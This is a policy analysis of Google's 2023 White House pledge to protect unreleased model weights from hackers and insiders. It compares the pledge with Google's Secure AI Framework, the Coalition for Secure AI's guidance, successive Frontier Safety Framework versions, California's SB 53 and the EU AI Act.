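# Google's 2023 White House pledge to secure unreleased model weights

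## What Google promised about unreleased model weights

On 21 July 2023, Google and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop artificial intelligence. In the third, here called the pledge, they promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models from hackers and from their own insiders. Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. The pledge commits the companies to limiting access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, running a program that detects insider threats, and keeping the weights in a secure environment. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, or an attacker using that person's account, steals or leaks the weights.

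### Model weights and the value of a stolen copy

A model's weights are numbers that are adjusted during training, using a very large amount of data, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without the company that made it.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive mainly because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

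RAND also argued for concentrating on weights because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff have to know it. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Most people who work with the weights don't need read access to the whole file and can use an interface that resists copying.

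A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safety measures. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs and ban abusive users, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. The copy keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but a thief can remove that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best tamper-resistant safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, likewise describes the removal of safeguards as quick and cheap. A closed model's stolen weights are the same kind of file, so there is little reason to expect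 a different result.

The developer also cannot take a copy back once it has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that after a developer deliberately publishes a model, hosting sites can delete it, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The same holds for a leak, and by 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

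### How the commitments came about

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the companies' request, the White House then held another meeting on cybersecurity threats, according to its fact sheet on the commitments, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The four companies signed the commitments in July, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The administration presented the commitments as a first step because it was also drafting an executive order on AI and wanted legislation. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

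American officials had been warning for months that foreign governments would try to steal AI technology. In the spring, General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, told a House subcommittee that his agency had urged US companies to secure their AI work because adversaries would target it. He did not name China, although the headline of Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) did. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, warned that China would apply its "playbook" of intellectual property theft to AI if other countries allowed it, according to Bloomberg News' *US Warns of China’s IP-Theft ‘Playbook’ for AI, Advanced Tech* (2023). A week after the White House announcement, senior FBI officials accused China of stealing American AI technology, according to VOA's *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology* (2023). White House official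 Anne Neuberger said the government was also briefing leading AI firms on how to defend themselves, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*.

In May 2023, before the pledge, officials of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research group, met a few members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at the group's British headquarters. They said they had begun to share less of their research because China might exploit it, and they asked for standards that would bind other researchers too, since one company's restraint would not solve a "collective action problem". When the lawmakers asked what stopped its staff from taking their talent to China, Google's representatives answered, "Candidly, nothing." This account comes from one unnamed source close to the committee, quoted by The Washington Times (2023); Google declined to answer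 the newspaper's questions. The reported worry was more about published research and departing staff than about weights, and The Washington Times made the connection to the pledge in its story on the July announcement.

### The pledge, clause by clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the pledge. In the heading of the third commitment, the companies pledge to "invest" in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the three sentences below it explain what that involves.

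The pledge first commits companies to treating unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats. For Google, that puts the weights in the same class as its other most closely guarded assets.

The plainest of the three duties is to limit access to the weights to people "whose job function requires it." The company decides which jobs those are, and the pledge sets no limit on the number of people, so a company could give a thousand engineers read access without breaking the pledge if it defined their jobs as requiring it. The pledge also doesn't distinguish between an engineer who can query a model and one who can copy its weights, although RAND's point about interfaces suggests that this distinction matters most.

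The insider threat program must be "robust", which the pledge does not define, and "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The second requirement is the closest the pledge comes to a measurable standard. It commits Google to protecting the weights as well as it already protects its most valuable secrets, so Google would break the promise if it guarded them less carefully. But an outsider could not check this without knowing how Google protects those other secrets, and two companies could keep the same promise at very different levels of security.

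Trade secrets may also be the wrong comparison. A company normally spends on protecting a secret in proportion to what it would lose. RAND argued that the theft of a sufficiently capable model would also harm the public, and that developers therefore have to plan for high-priority operations by foreign states, which discussions of commercial security often leave out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, go further and describe state threats to AI labs as more than any company can handle alone. (Some of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to those labs.) If they are right, a company could fully meet the pledge's standard and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

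Finally, companies must store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to "reduce the risk of unsanctioned ...". The words "work with" are useful because they extend the duty from storage to the machines on which staff train and run a model. But "appropriately" again lets the company decide how secure the environment must be, and almost any precaution will "reduce" a risk.

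The New York Times noted on the day of the announcement that the pledge did not specify what strict cybersecurity meant, and that the companies had an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished the report as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. The Times also pointed to Microsoft, another signatory, which was then dealing with a Chinese hack of US officials' emails. The hackers had somehow obtained a key for authenticating emails, so the protection Microsoft gave one of its most closely guarded pieces of code had not been enough.

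### Which models count

The pledge covers only "models in scope", which a separate clause defines as generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of models they had to surpass were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Amazon's Titan, the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google's own PaLM 2.

So the pledge did not protect the weights of PaLM 2, Google's leading language model when it signed, but only the weights of its successors. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, objected to the commitments as a whole for the same reason, since they did nothing about systems that people were already using.

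The clause contains no test of what makes one model more powerful than another. The word "overall" could exclude a model that was unusually good at one task, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but mediocre at everything else, even though its theft might be dangerous. Because the clause lists named models, "current" reads more naturally as the frontier in July 2023 than as one that moves with each new release. On that reading, the clause covers Google's later flagship models.

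When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed which models the commitments covered but kept the wording on weights. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, applies to any generative model that is more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". The change makes sense for signatories such as Salesforce or IBM, which might never build anything stronger than GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a modification of the commitments' scope, without separating the two groups of signatories. The difference is small for Google, whose new model would have to beat PaLM 2 under the September wording and the best model from any company under the July wording.

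### Does "unreleased" cover Gemini and Gemma?

The word "unreleased" matters because Google releases the weights of some models but not others. It keeps Gemini's weights private and offers the models to customers as a service over the internet. Gemma is an open-weight family, so anyone can download its weights.

"Unreleased" could mean that the company has not published the weights or that it has not yet launched the model. The table is based on the assumption that each model is powerful enough to be in scope, but some of the smaller Gemma models probably never were.

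| Weights | "Unreleased" means weights not published | "Unreleased" means model not launched |
|---|---|---|
| A new Gemini model still in training | Covered | Covered |
| A Gemini model that customers already use | Covered | Not covered |
| A Gemma model before Google publishes it | Covered | Covered |
| A Gemma model after publication | Not covered | Not covered |

The readings differ only on a Gemini model already in service, which is the most important case. It would be odd for the duties to end at launch, because the weights are worth just as much to a thief afterwards and may be harder to protect. RAND noted that a model that has to be available online around the clock is difficult to isolate.

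The wording gives some support to both readings. In the pledge, "unreleased" describes the weights and the stated danger is their "unsanctioned release", which favours the broader reading. So does the White House fact sheet's statement that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". But the scope clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among "currently released models", and none of their developers had published the weights, so "released" there plainly means launched. The pledge might still cover Gemini's weights if "proprietary and unreleased" in the heading means two separate classes of weights, but the sentence that introduces the duties uses only "unreleased".

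On balance, the broader reading is better because the narrower one defeats the purpose of the pledge. A company would still have some basis for arguing for the narrower reading.

Gemma is a simpler case because Google publishes its weights. They need the same care as any others in scope until publication, and afterwards there is nothing left to protect. In RAND's view, securing particular copies of a public model has no value. The pledge doesn't forbid publication, and under the fact sheet the company need only intend the release and consider the security risks. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called the lack of detail on how companies would make such decisions one of the most notable omissions. Kahn asked Meta, which was already publishing its LLaMA models, about this and concluded from the reply that it would keep publishing them and say it had considered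 the risks. Google can likewise publish Gemma's weights and say that it considered the risks.

Meta had shared the original LLaMA with research partners, and the full weights then leaked online, allegedly through one of them. Kahn thought another unintended leak like this would clearly violate the pledge. The full text is less strict. It commits companies to safeguards that reduce the risk of a leak but does not guarantee that none will happen, so a leak would be a reason to ask whether the safeguards existed.

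### What the pledge leaves out

The companies undertook the commitments "immediately", but the text sets no deadline for completing any of the three duties and no amount for the investment it requires. No one set up a way to monitor whether the companies keep these public promises, which Wang and colleagues consider a basic flaw in all eight commitments. Only the sixth commitment requires regular public reports, and these cover models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results. A company can therefore keep its promises without disclosing how it guards its weights. Some secrecy is reasonable because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker.

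The pledge also sets no penalty for breaking it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, found that the commitments were often broadly worded and had no enforcement mechanism, but still considered them the administration's most serious step so far towards regulating AI. Kahn thought the government could do little more than publicly shame a company that strayed from its promises.

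The pledge has no fixed end date. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify which country's regulations would count, or whether a law on one subject would end one commitment or all eight. Biden later issued an executive order on AI, which has since been repealed, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the repeal did not undo the commitments. The European Union now has rules that touch on AI developers' information security, so a company could argue that the condition has been met there. Google's 2023 pledge remains in effect until a regulation clearly replaces it.

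## What the Secure AI Framework and the Coalition for Secure AI do for weight security

Google released the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), guidance on protecting AI models, on 8 June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). That was six weeks before the White House announced the pledge, so SAIF alone can't show that the pledge changed anything at Google. Google could keep the pledge by continuing its existing practices, so SAIF could help show compliance if it described how Google protects its own weights. However, it is mostly advice for other organisations.

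### The six elements of SAIF

Google introduced SAIF as a "conceptual framework" and put "stealing the model" first among the risks it should help to reduce. Its six elements are to extend an organisation's existing security foundations to AI, include AI in threat detection and response, automate defences, apply consistent controls across platforms, keep testing and adjusting those controls, and assess the risks of an AI system in the context of the business that uses it.

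The framework's six elements are so general that an organisation could follow them all and still guard its weights poorly. For detection, Google's example was to monitor the inputs and outputs of generative AI systems for anomalies. That might expose someone misusing a running model, but it would miss an engineer who copied the weights file without sending the model a prompt.

Google also listed five steps it was taking to put SAIF "into action". It would work on industry standards, advise customers and governments, share intelligence about attacks, reward outside researchers for work on AI security, and offer secure products. The rewards could well improve Google's own systems, but none of the steps concerns who inside the company can access a model's weights.

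### Model exfiltration in SAIF's risk map

SAIF's website is more specific, matching 15 risks to the controls that reduce each one. One risk is model exfiltration, which for weights means copying them out of the developer's systems without permission. Google's *Risks* page says weights could be stolen by outsiders who hack into a cloud environment, by insiders, or by outside attackers who have taken over an insider's privileged account. The last two make up the insider threat in the pledge. Google's real-life example is the leak of Meta's Llama.

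Google also says a stored model's size is "fairly modest and not a major obstacle" to stealing it. RAND had counted the size of a leading model's weights, which run to terabytes, as an advantage for the defender. The two differ partly because Google's entry covers all kinds of models, including those that run on a user's own device, while RAND was writing about the largest. But even for the largest models, size slows a thief only if the company limits how much data can leave its network.

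Three controls address the risk: an inventory of models and data, control over access to them, and "secure-by-default" tooling, meaning software and hardware that are secure without extra configuration. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a 2025 guide by Curry and Beanish for Google's cloud customers, defines each control. Two of the controls correspond closely to duties in the pledge.

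| Duty in the pledge | Nearest SAIF control | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to weights by job need | Access controls: minimise internal access to weights, in storage and in use | Close |
| Run an insider threat detection program | None of the three; SAIF has a general threat detection control | Loose |
| Keep weights in a secure environment | Secure-by-default tooling: protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI assets | Close |

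The inventory supports all three duties, since a company can't restrict or watch copies of the weights that it has lost track of.

SAIF is stricter than the pledge about access. It calls for minimising access, so a company has to ask whether each engineer needs it, while the pledge lets the company define which jobs require it. SAIF's control also applies to models "in production use", so it covers a Gemini model that customers already use, which the pledge may not.

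SAIF is weakest on detection. In SAIF's entry on exfiltration, Google names insiders as possible thieves but doesn't list threat detection as a control. Google does include threat detection among the "assurance" controls that it says everyone should apply to every risk, so an organisation that followed SAIF in full would have some form of it.

Google treats cloning a model through its outputs as a separate risk, which it calls model reverse engineering. The attacker sends the model thousands of queries and trains another model to imitate the answers. Google's example is Alpaca 7B, which a Stanford team made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples of instruction-following. According to Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, the remedy for exfiltration is to fix weaknesses in the systems that store or run a model, while the remedy for cloning is to limit how many queries people can make through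 the model's application. A clone can be commercially damaging, but it has its own weights, and the original file never leaves the developer's servers. The three duties would do little to prevent cloning, because the attacker may be an ordinary paying customer.

### What Google tells its cloud customers about itself

Curry and Beanish's paper helps show how much SAIF reveals about Google. For each control, "What we do" describes the protections Google builds in, and "What you should consider" describes optional tools customers can switch on. They say the first part covers Google's foundation models as well as its cloud infrastructure, so it could have explained how Google guards Gemini.

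The "What we do" entry for access controls describes only encryption. Google encrypts customers' data, including the models they keep on its Vertex AI platform, in storage and in transit between its data centres. This stops someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but not an employee whose account has permission to read the decrypted file, and the pledge is about such employees. Curry and Beanish don't mention in this entry who at Google can access Gemini's weights, how many people can, or how the company decides.

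The paper's audience explains some of this, since a bank that rents Google's servers mainly wants to know about its own data. It doesn't explain all of it, because Curry and Beanish discuss Google's own models under other controls. They describe how Google filters Gemini's training data and how its staff attack the models to find weaknesses. They also say that Google's software development process helps to ensure the integrity of its models, meaning that nobody has altered them. They conspicuously leave out how Google controls access to the weights, though Google may prefer not to describe those defences in public.

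The optional tools show what Google can build. One puts a perimeter around a customer's projects and blocks data from leaving it, and Curry and Beanish recommend it against malicious insiders who try to take a model. Another encrypts a model in memory while it runs, so that even the cloud's administrators can't read it. A third gives customers a log of every time Google's staff access their data and lets them insist on approving that access beforehand. Google probably uses similar protections for Gemini, but this is an inference from its products, and outsiders have no such log for Gemini's weights.

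According to a footnote in the paper, Google Cloud logs administrators' actions by default, but logging access to data is optional. An insider only has to read the weights to steal them, so a customer who keeps the default settings could miss the most important evidence.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

In July 2024 Google and 13 other organisations launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) to develop shared guidance and tools. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote that Google had spent the past year bringing the coalition together, and presented it as the way to put SAIF into practice across the industry. OASIS Open, an international standards consortium, hosts it. Google was one of six founding "Premier Sponsors", with IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal, and the other founders included Amazon, Anthropic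 and OpenAI (CoSAI, 2024). Five of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 were founders, and Meta, a sixth, joined in February 2026. A Google employee, David LaBianca, is one of the two chairs of CoSAI's governing board.

CoSAI began with three workstreams. One covers the software supply chain, meaning everything that goes into an AI system and where it came from. Another prepares security teams for attacks that involve AI, and the third works on governance, including a checklist and a scorecard for assessing an organisation's security. CoSAI later added a fourth on AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. According to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*, by Cisco, another founding member, model theft was within the coalition's remit from the beginning.

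CoSAI's supply-chain group has come closest to the subject of the pledge. The group points out in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) that different teams usually train, fine-tune and deploy a model, and that the weights sit in separate storage between these stages. It calls storage a common route for insider threats and wants companies to strictly limit and monitor access to models, which is close to what the pledge requires.

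The insiders in CoSAI's examples mostly sabotage models rather than steal them. One changes the stored weights, which corrupts every product built on them. Another alters a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and then forces a restart so that training resumes from the altered copy. Strict access limits would also hinder a thief, but other measures are less useful against theft. For example, CoSAI recommends logging all "write operations" to protect stored training data, but a thief who only copies a file may not write anything to that storage.

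The paper also criticises SAIF, along with frameworks from Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, for typically concentrating on models already in service and neglecting weaknesses that arise during development. The pledge applies most clearly during development, but the gaps CoSAI names concern where models come from and whether anyone has altered them, rather than theft.

CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) is for enterprises that adopt AI. It advises them to watch for people who scrape a model's interface to extract its abilities, which is cloning in SAIF's terms.

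Since then CoSAI has focused mostly on AI agents. Its overview of its second year (CoSAI, 2026) lists six publications from September 2025 to May 2026. They cover signing model files, responding to AI incidents, the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to outside tools), the future of agent security, the identities and permissions of agents, and the division of responsibility for AI security. None of the titles is about how a developer protects its own weights. In August 2026 CoSAI published *Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat*, a post that treats AI agents, rather than employees, as the insiders.

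One of the publications the coalition had planned next, on "zero trust", could be relevant to weight security. Zero trust means checking every request for access, even one from inside a company's own network. Google did much of the early work on it for its own staff.

### Why a signature doesn't stop a copy

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), two of whose five editors work at Google, explains how a developer can sign a model so that recipients can tell whether its files have been changed. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The developer then lists the fingerprints in a manifest and signs it with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives the model can check the signature, recompute the fingerprints from their copy of the files, and compare them with the manifest. If the signature is valid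 and the fingerprints all match, the files are the ones the developer signed, but signing doesn't prevent anyone from stealing the weights.

Signing is a good defence against tampering. CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as it is trained, because an insider could otherwise alter it before publication. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Google's most obvious use for signing is with its open-weight Gemma models, because people who download a signed copy from a third-party site can confirm that it is the version Google released.

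None of this prevents copying. A perfect copy has the same fingerprints as the original, so a stolen model passes the check. The signature is also separate from the weights, so a thief can discard it and run the model just as well.

CoSAI says that signing helps developers detect "unauthorized distribution" of their models. It reasons that if a developer signs everything it releases, nobody else can pass off a model as that developer's. This exposes impostors, but a thief who wants to use Gemini privately has no reason to publish it. The fingerprints could help identify an exact copy that turned up online, but fine-tuning the copy would change them.

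Google's own classification is consistent with this. Curry and Beanish refer readers to the signing paper under integrity, and they list tampering and poisoned data, but not exfiltration, as the risks this control addresses.

### Shared standards and Google's own weights

In September 2025 Google donated SAIF material to CoSAI, including the risk map, which CoSAI now maintains. The map still lists model exfiltration as a risk. CoSAI also assigns the controls to seven kinds of actor, including model providers, so the map shows what a company in Google's position should do. However, the distinction between theft and cloning is now less clear, because CoSAI also put extracting a model through its interface under exfiltration when it matched the map to MITRE's catalogue of attacks.

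OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) contains the most direct statement about Google's own conduct. In it, Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, says that the donation will give other organisations the principles and practices that Google uses "to protect our own AI systems". SAIF calls for organisations to minimise internal access to their weights, so if the statement is accurate, Google does this too. But the statement is one sentence in a press release and includes no detail that anyone could check.

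This work arguably still makes Google's weights safer. Google builds its models partly with software that other people write, and SAIF's example of tampering is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models, through a component that PyTorch depended on. Better security practices among suppliers reduce that risk for everyone. Common standards also help with the collective problem that Google DeepMind officials raised with members of Congress in 2023, since a foreign government that can't get into one laboratory can try another with a similar model.

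These benefits are weak evidence of whether Google has kept its pledge, because they would exist even if Google guarded Gemini badly. A company can publish excellent advice on access control and still let too many of its own engineers read the weights, or it can protect them far better than its advice suggests. To judge Google's security, an outsider would need to know how many people can copy Gemini's weights, whether the company logs each time someone reads them, and other such facts. SAIF and CoSAI's guidance don't include this information, and Google's commitments about its own strongest models are in a separate document, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

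## Google's rules for its own weights, and the laws on the same subject

Google has publicly described its own security several times since 2023, mostly by naming its teams and systems. Its most direct statement about weights is on a web page for customers, where Google Cloud says that its foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Gemini) have "extensive access controls to prevent unauthorized copying or reading" and that it monitors for unauthorised actions. But Google Cloud, like Curry and Beanish, doesn't say who can still copy the weights.

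### Google's answers to governments

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, from later in 2023, goes through the White House commitments one by one. For the pledge, Google listed the launch of SAIF, which predated its signing. It also said it was still developing open-source security tools, along with internal standards and controls to "guarantee the provenance, confidentiality, and integrity of models across Google". Of these, confidentiality is the part that concerns theft. Google mentioned neither job-based limits on access nor an insider threat program, although the pledge calls for both.

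Google's AI research group, Google DeepMind (2023), was more specific that October, when it answered questions from the British government before the AI Safety Summit. It said that Google monitored all its products, services and infrastructure around the clock, "with a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse", and had several red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The group said it was building on these measures to prevent the exfiltration of weights that posed significant misuse risks, so it evidently considered its protection for the most dangerous models unfinished.

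In April 2025 Google answered a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, whose questions follow the pledge closely. The OECD asked how companies limit access to unreleased weights, how they keep work with weights in a secure environment, and whether they have an insider threat detection program. Google (2025) said it has such a program and cited the same dedicated team. On access, it said that it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, and that it was the first company to introduce zero-trust security. Much of this repeats its answer to the British government almost word for word, and neither answer contains a rule about who may read the weights. Asked how often it reviews its security measures, Google described "routine" audits but gave no interval.

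Google has been clearest about its insider threat program, since it has twice told governments that a specific team exists. Those statements don't show that the team would notice someone copying Gemini's weights.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more systematic, linking the protection of a model's weights to how dangerous the model is. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without precautions. For example, a model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with modest resources enough help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction to severely increase the expected harm.

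Google tests new frontier models with "early warning evaluations" to see how close they are to each critical level. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to leave time to prepare. When a model crosses that threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually includes security for the weights and safeguards on how people can use the model.

For most critical levels, Google recommends a security level based on RAND's five-step scale, which grades security by the attacker it should stop. The table shows how Google uses the scale in version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026.

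| RAND level | Attacker the defences should stop | Models for which Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Models that could add severely to harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, with extra measures ("2+") |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI development |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Models that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams |
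| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | None |

Google accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, yet it recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them. It argues that automated defences and other adaptations would limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. For weapons, it argues that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This overlooks the possibility that one group steals the weights and another uses them. For example, a capable thief could publish the weights for anyone to download.

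### How the security rules changed

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, contains Google's most concrete account of how it might restrict access to weights. It set out five levels of its own:

- **Level 0:** standard controls such as multi-factor authentication, which Google called the "status quo".
- **Level 1:** limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, with models in development kept apart from those in service.
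- **Level 2:** no one outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except where the business needs it.
- **Level 3:** anyone who can reach the weights alone must use a hardened, tamper-resistant workstation with extra logging.
- **Level 4:** people generally can't access the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval.

Google didn't say which security level it had reached. "Status quo" might suggest level 0, but Google could have meant the industry in general. It also hadn't yet decided which security level each dangerous capability required. If a model was about to reach a critical capability level before the right protection was ready, Google said it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level unprotected.

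That same month, Google and 15 other companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An earlier edition quotes the agreement, which lists "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" among the possible safeguards. This was Google's second public promise on the subject, and it also set no fixed standard.

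In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) assigned security levels to capabilities for the first time. It recommended level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Level 2 was a modest choice, since in 2024 Google had equated even its level 1 with roughly level 3 on an interim version of RAND's scale.

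Google also replaced its own levels with RAND's, adopting RAND's general principles but not its list of concrete measures. Leaving out the list was partly justified, since RAND had warned against treating it as a compliance standard. The change still made the framework harder to check, because an auditor can find out whether engineers use hardened workstations but has to judge whether security is "generally aligned with" level 2.

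Google also made version 2.0 conditional on what other companies did, saying that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The promise to pause became weaker too, since a response plan now only "may involve" a pause. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a collective-action problem, much as the group's officials had described withholding research when they met members of Congress in 2023. That is a reasonable point about the benefit to society, but Google's pledge to the White House to protect its weights was not conditional on what its competitors did.

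In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the condition but added another way to meet the standard. Once a model reached a critical level, its weights needed either the recommended security or security that Google "otherwise" judged adequate, for example because it matched what other developers used for similar models. Google could therefore meet the standard with weak security if every other developer also protected such models poorly.

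Version 3.0 no longer explicitly mentions a pause. METR still lists Google among the companies with conditions for halting development, presumably because a model that reaches a critical level must pass these tests before Google considers further development acceptable.

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (2026), moved closer to the pledge by raising the recommended security for models that pose weapons, cyberattack or manipulation risks from level 2 to "Security Level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The added measures "may include" insider risk teams, background checks, red teams that imitate skilled attackers, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour. Google had promised in July 2023 to guard against insiders, but until April 2026 the level it recommended for these models was not designed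 to stop them.

The new level may not have required much new work. In 2023 Google already claimed to have a dedicated insider threat team, red teams and round-the-clock monitoring. Preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone is one of the most useful defences against a lone insider, but Google still places it at level 3. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon can therefore meet level 2+ even if individual engineers can copy it by themselves.

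Google did not publicise the change. It added a note about version 3.1 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its announcement of the previous version, but the note doesn't mention level 2+.

### What the framework commits Google to

Google recommends the security levels to the whole field as the minimum that all developers should apply, and says they will be of "limited social utility" if only some do. It is most emphatic about level 4, which it says the whole field must adopt.

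For its own models, Google DeepMind makes a narrower commitment. It will accept the risk from a model that has reached a critical level only if the weights have the recommended security, it judges the existing security adequate, or it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It can also lower a recommended level, for instance if similar public models have weaker protection. Google has therefore committed to making a judgement about security, which it can do without meeting level 2+.

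None of the four versions states which security level Google has reached. In version 3.1, Google says it uses "state-of-the-art" measures and that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. It also lists background checks and access restrictions among its "baseline controls" when explaining why it needs no extra measures against employees who might misuse a dangerous model. This describes current practice but gives no detail about who has access.

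Google publishes safety test results for Gemini in model cards and technical reports. It told the OECD that the cards cover limitations, safeguards and safety performance, but cited none of them when the OECD asked about weights.

The framework also covers fewer models than the pledge, which applies to the unreleased weights of every model in scope. Google recommends security levels only for models that have reached a critical level. Another weakness is that Google carries out its full assessment before a model's first external release, and a thief could take the weights before then, though Google may run lighter tests earlier. A model reaches the level 3 threshold when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, so it must already have been in use inside Google by that point. The alert thresholds should give some warning, if Google sets them low enough.

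A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the latest version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed level 2+ but objected that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Google says it will involve external experts "as needed", without saying when, in what role or with what information. The reviewer also found the new governance section thin, because it doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

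These objections matter especially for weight security because outsiders can test a released model's safeguards but can't check who has access to its weights. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests that federal policymakers consider an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI under government supervision. It offers the body that polices American stockbrokers as one example to follow. Such a regulator could in principle inspect Google's security without publishing the details, but the proposal doesn't bind Google to anything now.

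### The executive order, SB 53 and the EU code

The pledge lasts until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", and governments have addressed weight security at least three times since Google signed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government who possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. It set no minimum standard for those measures, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Apple signed the commitments nine months after Biden issued the order, so his White House evidently didn't think the order had replaced them.

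California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is closest to the pledge in its wording. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text METR quotes. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

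SB 53 therefore gives legal force to rules that a company could previously ignore with little consequence, but it lets the company write those rules. Google's framework lets Google decide whether its own security is adequate, so California would struggle to prove a breach unless Google had made no such judgement or had misled the public about it. SB 53 would be a weak replacement for the pledge because it requires a company to describe and follow its practices but does not require any particular protection.

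The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. Google has signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must aim to stop at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code also calls for restricted access to weights, encrypted storage and background checks, so it covers all three duties in the pledge. These protections must last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they clearly apply to a Gemini model already in service, which the pledge may not cover.

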